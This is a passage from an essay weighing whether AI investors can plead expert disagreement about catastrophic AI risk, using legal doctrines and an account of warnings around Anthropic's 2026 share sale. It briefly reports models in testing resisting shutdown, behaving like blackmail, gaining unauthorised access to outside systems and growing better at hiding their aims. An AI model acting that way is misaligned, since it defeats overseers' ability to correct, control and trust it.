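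The lawyers Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon (2026) warn in *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms* that if the verdict stood, banks would have to look into how foreign governments treat their own people, and some would stop lending in poor countries that need the money. This is a real drawback of a "should have known" rule. Investors held responsible for every danger they should have noticed might avoid useful but risky technologies as well as reckless ones.

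The legality of the transactions matters more to the court than it should to anyone judging AI investors morally. Funding an AI company is lawful, but lawful acts can still be wrong. The Swiss regulator found no breach of Swiss sanctions but still concluded that BNP Paribas had "exposed itself to unduly high legal and reputational risks".

The bank also had less room than AI investors do to doubt that anything wrong was happening, because newspapers and governments had reported the atrocities in Sudan for years. The bank disputes whether its services had anything to do with them. With AI, the link between the investors' money and the models is obvious, and the dispute is about whether building the models is wrong. Under a "should have known" rule, an investor would therefore be at fault only if a careful inquiry would have shown that the risk was unjustified, which is much harder to establish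 than the fact that a massacre took place.

### The copied deep fryer

Courts call it wilful blindness when someone, such as an investor, suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out, and they treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In the leading American case, a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except its appearance and supplied the copies to an American firm. It then asked a US patent lawyer whether it was free to sell the product, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and approved the sale. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

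In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices held that the jury had enough evidence to find Pentalpha wilfully blind. The Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices meant this to be harder to prove than recklessness. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by treating the two as the same.

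An investor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% doesn't believe one is highly probable, so the test doesn't treat them as knowing that one will happen. But they could still be willfully blind to other facts. An investor might be nearly sure that a company's safety staff are alarmed, or that its internal tests have gone badly, and cancel a call with a departing researcher to avoid hearing about it. A fund might hire a consultant to review the company's risks and leave the researcher's resignation letter out of the file. Pentalpha did nearly the same with its lawyer, and the consultant's approval would be worth as little.

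Most of the dictators in Dana's experiment probably would not have met the legal test for wilful blindness. They thought there was an even chance that their choice would hurt the stranger, which may not count as a high probability, and they avoided the truth by doing nothing. Larson and Capra's dictators, who opened a folder marked "do not reveal", come closer to deliberate avoidance. Irene, the fund manager who left a colleague's reply to the sceptics unopened, would not meet the test either, because she expected reading it to waste an evening. The test has to cover only the worst cases of avoiding the truth, because the law punishes those cases as if the person had known. Someone who does not meet it may still have been reckless or careless.

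### Doctors who follow one school of thought

In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at Friern Hospital in London, had electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The shock causes violent muscle spasms. Some doctors gave patients a relaxant drug to prevent injuries, some had nurses hold the patient down, and some did neither, because the drug had a small risk of killing the patient and they thought restraint made fractures more likely. Bolam's doctor gave no drug, and the staff only supported his chin and shoulders. He broke his pelvis on both sides.

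At the trial in 1957, Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of skilled doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would disagree. The jury found for the hospital. This rule, known as the Bolam test, is the best support English law offers for the argument from disagreement, because a court decides only whether the defendant's school of thought is a responsible one, not which school is correct.

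The judge set one limit: a doctor can't pig-headedly carry on with an old technique once informed opinion has turned against it. Forty years later the House of Lords added another in the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with breathing trouble at St Bartholomew's Hospital. A nurse called the senior doctor twice, but the doctor didn't come. The boy's heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but she said that even if she had, she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway, which was the only thing that would have saved him. The case therefore depended on whether leaving out the tube would have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have used one, and three said it would have been reasonable not to.

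Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that supporting expert opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis. Where the question involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have weighed them and reached a defensible conclusion. He added that a judge will very seldom be right to find that a competent expert's opinion fails this test. The opinion of the three defence experts passed because intubating a small child is itself dangerous and the boy had seemed well between attacks, so the family lost.

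Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave two earlier cases to show that an expert opinion can fail. In one, a doctor saw that a patient's skin infection could lead to puerperal fever, a dangerous illness that follows childbirth, and didn't give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they wouldn't have either, but the court found him negligent because the danger was grave and penicillin was cheap and easy to give. In the other, a lender's solicitors in Hong Kong handed over mortgage money in return for a promise that the borrower's solicitor would deliver the documents later, and the borrower's solicitor ran off with the money. Almost every solicitor in Hong Kong worked this way, but the judges found the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to guard against.

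An investor could use the Bolam test by pointing to qualified people who think it reasonable to go on building frontier AI. The Bolitho condition would exclude some of them. Most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence, and a machine learning expert who doesn't know the arguments that rely on it can't have weighed them. But the sceptics in the eight-week adversarial collaboration studied the other side's case at length and still put the risk at about 0.12%. A judge following *Bolitho* would very probably accept their estimate as a responsible opinion about how likely a catastrophe is.

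That wouldn't make 0.12% an acceptable risk. English law has separated these two questions in medicine since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court decided Nadine Montgomery's case. She was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a normal birth. Her doctor didn't mention this, because the chance of serious injury to the baby was small and she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Other doctors would have kept quiet too, but the court held that the Bolam test didn't apply. Medical opinion can show which treatments are sensible, but the patient decides which risks to take, so the doctor must tell her about any risk she would be likely to care about.

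On this approach, AI experts can help estimate the probability of catastrophe (*p*), but they have no special authority to decide the highest acceptable risk (*t*). If anyone has that authority, it's the people who would be exposed to the risk.

There are other reasons to doubt that the Bolam test suits investors. A doctor with a sick patient has to do something, and every option open to Bolam's doctor carried some danger, whereas an investor can buy government bonds. The patient also stood to benefit from the treatment and had agreed to it, though without being warned about fractures. Finally, hospitals that use a drug can eventually be compared with hospitals that don't, so bad medical practices get abandoned, but no such comparison is possible for an AI catastrophe.

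### One warning in a scientific journal

The law gives manufacturers much less protection. Under a European directive of 1985, anyone injured by a defective product can claim from its producer without proving that the producer was careless. But the producer can use the "development risks defence" if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

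The British version of the rule was based on what a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to have discovered. The European Commission took the UK to court, arguing that this excused producers who did no worse than their competitors. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that British judges would apply the wording wrongly. But the Court also said that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, as long as it was accessible at the time, regardless of whether the producer had it or what was usual in the industry.

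Before the judges ruled, their adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had said that he didn't equate the state of knowledge with the majority view among scientists. In his view, if even one isolated scientist has warned that a product may be dangerous, the risk is no longer unforeseeable and the manufacturer can't use the defence, because isolated opinions sometimes turn out to be right. This applies only if the warning was accessible. Tesauro contrasted an American academic who publishes in an international English-language journal with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local one. A European company could hardly be expected to know about the second researcher's work.

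Pascal attacked the Jesuit doctrine that an act is excused if a single learned man permits it. Tesauro's rule is almost the reverse, because a single scientist's warning of a danger is enough to take the excuse away.

This approach leaves little room for the defence that nobody could have known, as an English case shows. More than a hundred people caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew at the time that some donated blood carried a hepatitis virus and would probably make people ill, but it had no test for the virus. In 2001 the High Court held that the defence didn't apply, because the danger was known even though nobody could find it in any particular bag.

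An AI developer is in a similar position if it releases a system knowing that such systems might be dangerous but unable to tell whether this one is. The defence will soon cover AI explicitly, because the EU's new product liability directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence and bases the test on the objective state of knowledge, not what the company itself knew. It also extends the test to the period after release in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates. Countries can withhold the defence for particular kinds of product for a good public reason.

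Shareholders aren't liable under the directive, so it affects investors only if the company has to pay. Tesauro's rule would be far too strict as a rule about blame. Somebody has probably published a warning about nearly every product, and a company that ignores one bad paper about its toasters hasn't done anything shameful. Product liability can be this strict because it decides who pays for an injury rather than who deserves blame. Tesauro also relied on the fact that producers earn money from the product and can insure themselves or do more research.

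Part of his reasoning still applies to investors. An investor who goes ahead despite an accessible and credible warning has chosen to run the risk, and can't call a later disaster unforeseeable. A warning is credible if it comes from people with relevant expertise or inside knowledge who give reasons that others can examine. Well-known scientists published warnings about AI catastrophe in English, and newspapers reported them, so nobody who invests professionally in AI can compare these warnings to a paper in a Manchurian journal.

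### What the pharmacies really thought

The American retail chains SuperValu and Safeway came closer than anyone else to making the investors' argument when defending themselves against fraud claims. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, often limit what they pay a pharmacy for a drug to its "usual and customary" price. The chains sold drugs cheaply through discount schemes but reported their higher list prices. Whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who "knowingly" submit false claims to the government. The chains replied that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it as meaning list prices, so they couldn't have known their claims were false.

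The whistleblowers had evidence that the chains believed the discounted prices were the usual ones, and that the chains had tried to hide them from regulators. A lower court decided that this didn't matter. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), holding that the test is what the defendant thought when it made the claim, not what somebody else might reasonably have thought. The justices didn't decide whether the chains were liable, and sent the cases back to the lower courts.

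"Experts reasonably disagree about AI" is the same kind of argument. It shows that a reasonable person could think the risk is low, but not whether this investor did. Suppose a fund estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10% in an internal memo and calls it "not our problem". The fund can't excuse itself by finding a professor who says 0.1%, because it didn't believe the professor. A fund that starts reading the sceptics only after journalists call also can't claim they shaped its decision, just as the pharmacies couldn't rely on a reading of the rules that their lawyers thought of later.

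The ruling also makes it easier to hold defendants liable for deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech*, a defendant had to believe that the hidden fact was highly probable. Under the False Claims Act, it's enough to be aware of a substantial risk that a claim is false and intentionally avoid checking. An investor who believes there's a 10% chance of something terrible would fall well short of the first standard but might meet the second.

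Under this approach, a pharmacy that honestly misread the phrase hasn't committed fraud, however unreasonable its reading, unless it saw a substantial risk of being wrong and went ahead anyway. By the same logic, an investor who truly thinks that AI is harmless wouldn't be liable. This suits a fraud statute, since fraud is a kind of lying, but it suits a danger to other people less well, because a sincere belief can be careless or can grow out of the money at stake. The Swiss rule in the BNP Paribas case would cover an investor whose sincere belief was careless, but the Supreme Court's reading of the False Claims Act wouldn't.

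### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Judges have good reasons for applying such different rules, and the differences help to show which case an investor most resembles.

| Rule | Who bears the risk | Did they agree to it? | Do the defendant's private doubts matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolam and Bolitho (doctors) | A patient who hopes to benefit | Yes, to the treatment | Hardly; what matters is whether a responsible body of opinion supports the practice |
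| EU product liability | Users and bystanders | Users chose the product but not the defect; bystanders chose nothing | No; what matters is what anyone could have discovered |
| Taamneh (helpers) | Strangers | No | Yes, weighed against the size of the help |
| BNP Paribas verdict (a bank) | Sudanese civilians | No | They help to prove the case, but carelessness is enough |
| SuperValu (fraud) | Taxpayers | No | Yes, they decide the case |

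Divided expert opinion is a full defence only for doctors, who are also the only defendants with a patient who agreed to the treatment and hopes to gain from it. The public never agreed to the risk from AI. It may share in the benefits, which puts it in a better position than the Sudanese refugees, but the investors will get most of the profits. Investors are more like manufacturers than doctors, and manufacturers lose the defence once somebody has published an accessible warning.

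Investors can object that this is unfair because they neither design nor sell the product. The objection has some force, and *Taamneh* supports it for people whose help is small or routine. It is weaker for a cloud company that supplies the chips, holds a large stake and has engineers working alongside the developer's own. That company is more like Linda Hamilton, who kept the ledgers, than like Twitter, but an important difference is that Hamilton knew the business was criminal.

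Suppose two funds have each put $500 million into the same AI company, and the company's conduct is in fact unjustifiably dangerous. One fund's partners spent two months on the question, talked to both worried and sceptical researchers, and concluded that the risk was about one in ten thousand. The other fund's partners thought it was about one in ten and invested because a rival was about to. Both can truthfully say that experts disagree. Under a rule like the one in *SuperValu*, only the first fund has a defence, and it would probably have one under a "should have known" rule too. The Bolam test would protect both funds, because it depends on what responsible experts think, not on what the defendant thought. That is tolerable in a hospital, where a doctor with private doubts can at worst give a patient a treatment that many good doctors would have given. It is much harder to accept when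 the doubting party is paid to go ahead and the people at risk never had a chance to refuse.

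## What AI investors were told and how they responded

Outsiders can rarely find out what a fund's partners privately thought about the danger of AI when they invested. It is easier to establish what they could have known, because most of the warnings were public and dated. In one of the earliest, Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped start OpenAI later that year.

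### Backers who shared the worry

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021. He had been giving money to AI safety research for years and had been an early investor in DeepMind. He has said that he expected such companies to find money anyway and wanted to take the place of investors who didn't care about safety. By April 2023 he doubted that this had worked, and he recognized that a company founded for safety was also another competitor.

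Tallinn can't use expert disagreement as an excuse, because he took the danger seriously when he invested. His justification passes the test Gardner set for the arms dealer, since he invested in order to displace worse investors. Whether it succeeds depends on what would have happened without him. If other investors were ready to take his place, his money changed little and he may have gained some influence. If a new company with no product would have struggled to find a first backer, he displaced nobody and helped add a competitor to the race.

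Ian Hogarth, a British investor in dozens of AI start-ups, drew a different conclusion in April 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the Financial Times, he wrote that he would keep backing companies that worked on safety or made narrowly useful AI, but could no longer invest in those that added to the race. He could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe no better than other investors could. His decision shows that an investor in doubt can turn down one part of an industry and still fund the rest, though it doesn't show that the others were wrong to carry on.

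### Marc Andreessen's case against the danger

Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has backed several AI developers, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that the fear of AI killing everyone is a "category error". He wrote that living things have goals because evolution gave them some, whereas AI is math and code that people build and control. He also complained that the fear can't be tested, and that some executives who ask for regulation want protection from competitors.

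Andreessen was sure of his opinion, like Irene, the fund manager who believed the sceptics. He didn't claim that nobody knows, so any excuse he has depends on how carefully he formed that opinion. His first argument doesn't address instrumental convergence, which applies to any system that pursues an objective, whether or not evolution gave it desires.

More evidence on this point has appeared since 2023. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail" in testing, according to Direct Message News. Other evidence fits Andreessen's view better. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, and that the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.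 Those models sound like tools, though ones that people didn't fully control. An investor who still relied on the 2023 essay in 2026 should at least have looked at these incidents.

### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Signers did not have to name a probability, so someone who put the chance at 0.1% could have signed in good conscience.

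That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's wording was broader and included deliberate misuse. Even so, anyone who funded Anthropic after that could have learned that its chief executive saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on that scale.

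On a web page about its structure, OpenAI advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That warning concerned their returns. The company was blunter with the public in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction and that it had no solution for steering or controlling them.

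Jan Leike, who co-led that team, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter seeking protection for staff who warn the public. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Four months later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI.

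That letter casts doubt on the claim that nobody knows, because the claim suggests that everyone is equally uninformed. No document in a company's files could settle how likely a catastrophe is. But if the 13 were right, the companies held some useful evidence, and large investors were much better placed than the public to ask for it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. They treated the lack of agreement among experts as a reason to wait. An investor could agree and still say that people who went ahead aren't to blame, because what to do and whom to blame are separate questions. But an investor who had read the statement could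 no longer assume that disagreement favours going ahead.

### A resignation before the sale

Private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) calls the demand "relentless". On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By August Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from prospective investors in San Francisco, according to Gizmodo, which cites CNBC. The risk that made news then was public hostility to AI companies and their data centres.

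On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives': former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

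Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with Coxon in a reply and estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He said he thought the company was doing what it could, but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system's aims in line with people's and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he didn't say how he reached it. Still, his post meets most of the conditions for a credible warning. He has relevant expertise and inside knowledge, he still works for the company, and his employer was about to sell shares. He also cited the missing plan, a reason others can examine. Coxon gave no probability, but his account of why worried researchers keep working is useful to investors because it suggests that the presence of serious people at a company isn't evidence that they think the work is safe.

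Some people thought the warnings were good for business. The Associated Press reports that sceptics see talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied his posts were a "marketing stunt". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the UK minister Darren Jones wrote that opinion ranged from fear of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before companies went public. In October the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

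An investor may sincerely believe that the warnings were all marketing. But it would be strange to invest in Anthropic while believing that its leaders mislead the public about the risk of human extinction. Marketing is also a poor explanation for the actions of Coxon, who gave up his job and joined a protest against the company.

### The sentence in the prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The risk factors section, where a company lists what could go wrong, fills 93 of the 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mills, in an updated version of her article, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

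In the best-known sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies don't develop and run it with appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it, or if it operates with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the sentence in full.

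Newspapers have dropped the qualifications in Anthropic's prospectus. A columnist for The Independent, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), wrote that according to the prospectus the technology simply "poses" these risks. Anthropic's wording is weaker in two ways. Anthropic reported that people are concerned, which would be true even if every manager thought the concerns were silly, and the concern is about what could happen without proper safeguards. The sentence gives no probability and doesn't mention Anthropic's own models.

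It doesn't describe a disagreement either, because it mentions informed people who are worried, some of them inside the company, but nobody who thinks the danger is small. Suppose the shipowner in the first section had written to the lender, "Some of our own engineers are concerned that ships like ours could sink if badly maintained." The lender couldn't call that letter evidence that the engineers were divided. It would be notice of a possible danger, and the lender's obvious next question would be how well the owner maintains the ship.

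Anthropic answered the equivalent question elsewhere in the same document. It wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete", that people have got around them before and may do so again, and that they may not work as intended. It also wrote that its models' capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability" to put matching safety measures in place. As models get better at hiding their aims, the company's ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline", Nolan reports. In other places Anthropic stated a concern as its own rather than reporting other people's, writing that "there is a risk that such systems could" take harmful actions at scale without human intervention.

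Harmful actions at scale needn't mean extinction, so a careful reader still wouldn't have a number. But the reader would know which numbers to look for:

chance of catastrophe = chance that safeguards are inadequate × chance of catastrophe if they are

An investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that the safeguards will be inadequate, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are, should put the risk at 3%, not counting any catastrophe that happens despite adequate safeguards. The conditions in the sentence reassure only someone who has a reason to think inadequate safeguards are very unlikely, and the rest of the prospectus gives reasons to think otherwise.

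The usual reply is that nobody should read risk factors so closely, because lawyers write them defensively. A warning in a prospectus helps the company if shareholders lose money and sue, and an unnecessary warning does it almost no harm. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. SpaceX listed only 38 pages of them, however, and Mills says no other company in modern history has warned of anything so extreme. The State of AI, a website about the industry, points out that Anthropic had discussed extinction for years at little risk to itself, whereas a company is legally responsible for what it tells buyers in a prospectus.

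The reply is partly right. The section's length is poor evidence about the danger, and a buyer who had seen only the prospectus could reasonably have suspected that the lawyers were being cautious. But Hubinger's post and Amodei's estimate didn't come from a legal department, so even a buyer who ignores the 93 pages has to account for the post and the estimate.

### What buyers said they considered

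Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck published interviews with people who analyse or invest in AI companies (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P answered "No" when Peck asked whether they cared about an AI apocalypse, and said that whether a company ends civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in their meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried" about the end of humanity than about security or operational failures that cost money, citing a faulty update that wiped out much of the value of the software company CrowdStrike.

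These accounts come from a few interviews, and analysts aren't buyers. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map", and some feared that talk of doom would provoke the White House into taking a stake in the company and diluting theirs. But none of the people Peck quoted said that they had weighed the expert estimates and found them inconclusive. As argued in section two, a doubt can excuse an investment only if it played some part in the decision. On this evidence, many investors left the danger out because it wasn't their job, without doubting that it was serious or concluding that it was small.

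There is a respectable financial reason for leaving out the risk of extinction. Suppose that an Anthropic share and a government bond will each be worth $100 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, each is worth $90 on average, and a buyer choosing between them has no reason to prefer the bond. Since extinction would destroy every asset, its probability hardly affects which asset to buy. Malek's smaller disasters do affect the choice, because they would hurt one company without destroying the rest of the market.

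This reasoning explains why sensible investors ignored the subject, but it doesn't excuse them, because it considers only their portfolios. A factory owner could use similar reasoning to ignore a river the factory had poisoned if nobody could sue over it. The reasoning also implies that strong demand for the shares isn't evidence that buyers thought the danger was small, because they would have paid about the same if they had thought it large.

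Peck also reports the idea that AI's danger is a selling point, because governments and companies will have to spend money defending themselves against it. An investor who is counting on that spending can't easily say that the danger is speculative, though they could consistently reply that they expect cyberattacks rather than extinction. According to Direct Message News, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies' leaders warn the public about self-improving AI and then boast to prospective investors in private meetings that it is their "competitive advantage". If he is right, some investors were offered the feature that most alarms safety researchers as a reason to invest.

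### New money and second-hand shares

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, for a total of $81.3 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17 and fell below $83 within days. Someone who bought in the offering paid Anthropic, while someone who bought at $97 an hour before the market closed paid another shareholder. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the second buyer's contribution is close to zero. It isn't exactly zero, since people paid $83 partly because they expected to be able to sell, and a high share price helps a company raise more money and pay its staff in shares.

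A single share was one part in 980 million of what the company raised, so a small saver who bought ten contributed very little, though small buyers together contributed more. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering reserving 15% to 20% of the shares for individuals, which would have come to between $12 billion and $16 billion. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said that individuals are less sensitive to price than institutions, so a sale that relies on them lets the banks charge more for the shares.

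Investing also gave them little influence. Anthropic disclosed that its governance may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors, according to Law360. An investor who says "I'll buy now and push for safety later" therefore needs to explain how they would push.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the sale on behalf of savers. On 27 October she sent Amodei four pages of questions and asked for answers by 3 November. She wrote that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". She asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology wouldn't threaten humanity's existence, and how it justified a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, she also asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how raising money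 through a listing would affect the risk. The last question matters most for complicity, because if the money doesn't increase the danger, the people who supplied it are much less responsible.

The sale went ahead, and the day before trading began, Warren complained on X that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threats to Americans' retirement savings. Her main concern was that savers could lose money. They could avoid that by not buying shares, but people at risk from the technology itself can't opt out.

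The investor David Sacks favours faster AI development and accuses Anthropic of exploiting safety fears for political advantage. He too said that the sale "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. Investors could want the claims checked before the sale without sharing Coxon's fears.

### The claim that careful building is enough

Anthropic's founders presented the share sale as a way to reduce the danger from AI. In their letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. When he rang the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei promised that the company would move only as fast as it could while staying confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson who described the aim as "a race to the top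 on safety", in which the company shows that an AI developer can be careful and still succeed commercially.

This is a hopeful claim about how competitors will respond. If it is true, investors have a justification and don't need an excuse, and they can compare it with the company's record. A Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. In the draft prospectus, the company said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

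None of this proves that the company is careless, since computing power is a crude measure of effort and a new model can be safer than the one it replaces. But safety researchers outside the company are now divided over whether it helps. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Hubinger, who still works there and defends the company's intentions, doesn't claim that it is on track to solve the problem. An investor who relies on the company building AI carefully should be able to explain why they are more optimistic than Hubinger.

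### Spending money on the dispute

Investors have also paid to influence what governments do about AI. In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million for American elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored a state law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

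People can oppose such a law without believing that AI is safe. Leading the Future says it wants one national set of rules rather than a different set in each state, and some of its supporters worry about losing ground to China. A donor might hold these opinions and sincerely not know how likely a catastrophe is. But someone who doesn't know how dangerous the systems are has a reason to want incident reports, which would help settle the question. Spending money to defeat the person who asked for them is hard to reconcile with the plea that the evidence is too thin. Tobacco companies were similarly inconsistent when they complained about the evidence while working to obscure it.

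People who worry about AI risk also spend money to influence policy. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's critics think this donation was self-interested too, because regulation would protect the company from smaller rivals. Anthropic doesn't claim to be ignorant of the risks, so the donation doesn't undermine that excuse. Most investors in AI companies gave nothing to either side, so these donations don't affect their excuse.

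### How much the date matters

The first investors in AI companies had less to go on than later ones, and their excuse is correspondingly better. But they supplied a tiny share of the money. The Anthropic rounds below show how much arrived after each set of warnings:

| Round | Raised | Warnings already public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $124 million | Altman's 2015 post and academic work on AI risk |
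| February 2026 | $30 billion | Also the 2023 statement, Amodei's estimate and the staff letter of 2024 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | The same |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Also Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the prospectus |

Anthropic raised about $700 million in 2021 and 2022 combined, and roughly 250 times as much in its three rounds of 2026. Very little of the funding can therefore be defended on the grounds that it was invested before the companies' own heads warned of extinction.

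Someone who invested in 2021 and later lost confidence can't undo the investment, because selling the shares doesn't take the money back from the company. But each new funding round is a new decision, and an early investor who put in more money in 2026 had the same information as everyone else.

The November buyers had a worse excuse than the May buyers, since they had read about Coxon and could read the prospectus, but the gap is not as large as it might seem. Hubinger's figure made headlines, but Amodei had given a range of 10% to 25% almost three years earlier, and Coxon's posts contained no new experiment. The difference was that more people had heard the warnings. That matters for an ordinary saver, who could easily have missed a podcast in 2023 but not the front pages of September 2026. It makes almost no difference for a fund that led a private round in May, because the fund could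 have asked Amodei about his estimate before investing.

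## How much inquiry investors owe before funding

A fund that led one of Anthropic's private rounds could have asked Dario Amodei how he arrived at his estimate of AI risk. It is harder to say whether it should have, because there is always another report to read or researcher to call, and an investor who had to consult every source would never fund anything. So an investor who pleads ignorance needs some idea of how much inquiry would have been enough.

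### The owner of the emigrant ship

The best-known argument for a duty to inquire comes from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. Instead he tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

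Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he got his belief by stifling his doubts and so "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The case shows that a sincere belief is a poor excuse when the believer reached it by suppressing doubts and other people bore the risk. It shows less about how much an honest owner would have to investigate. The owner could have settled the matter by paying for an inspection, but an AI investor can't buy one that settles whether a catastrophe will happen.

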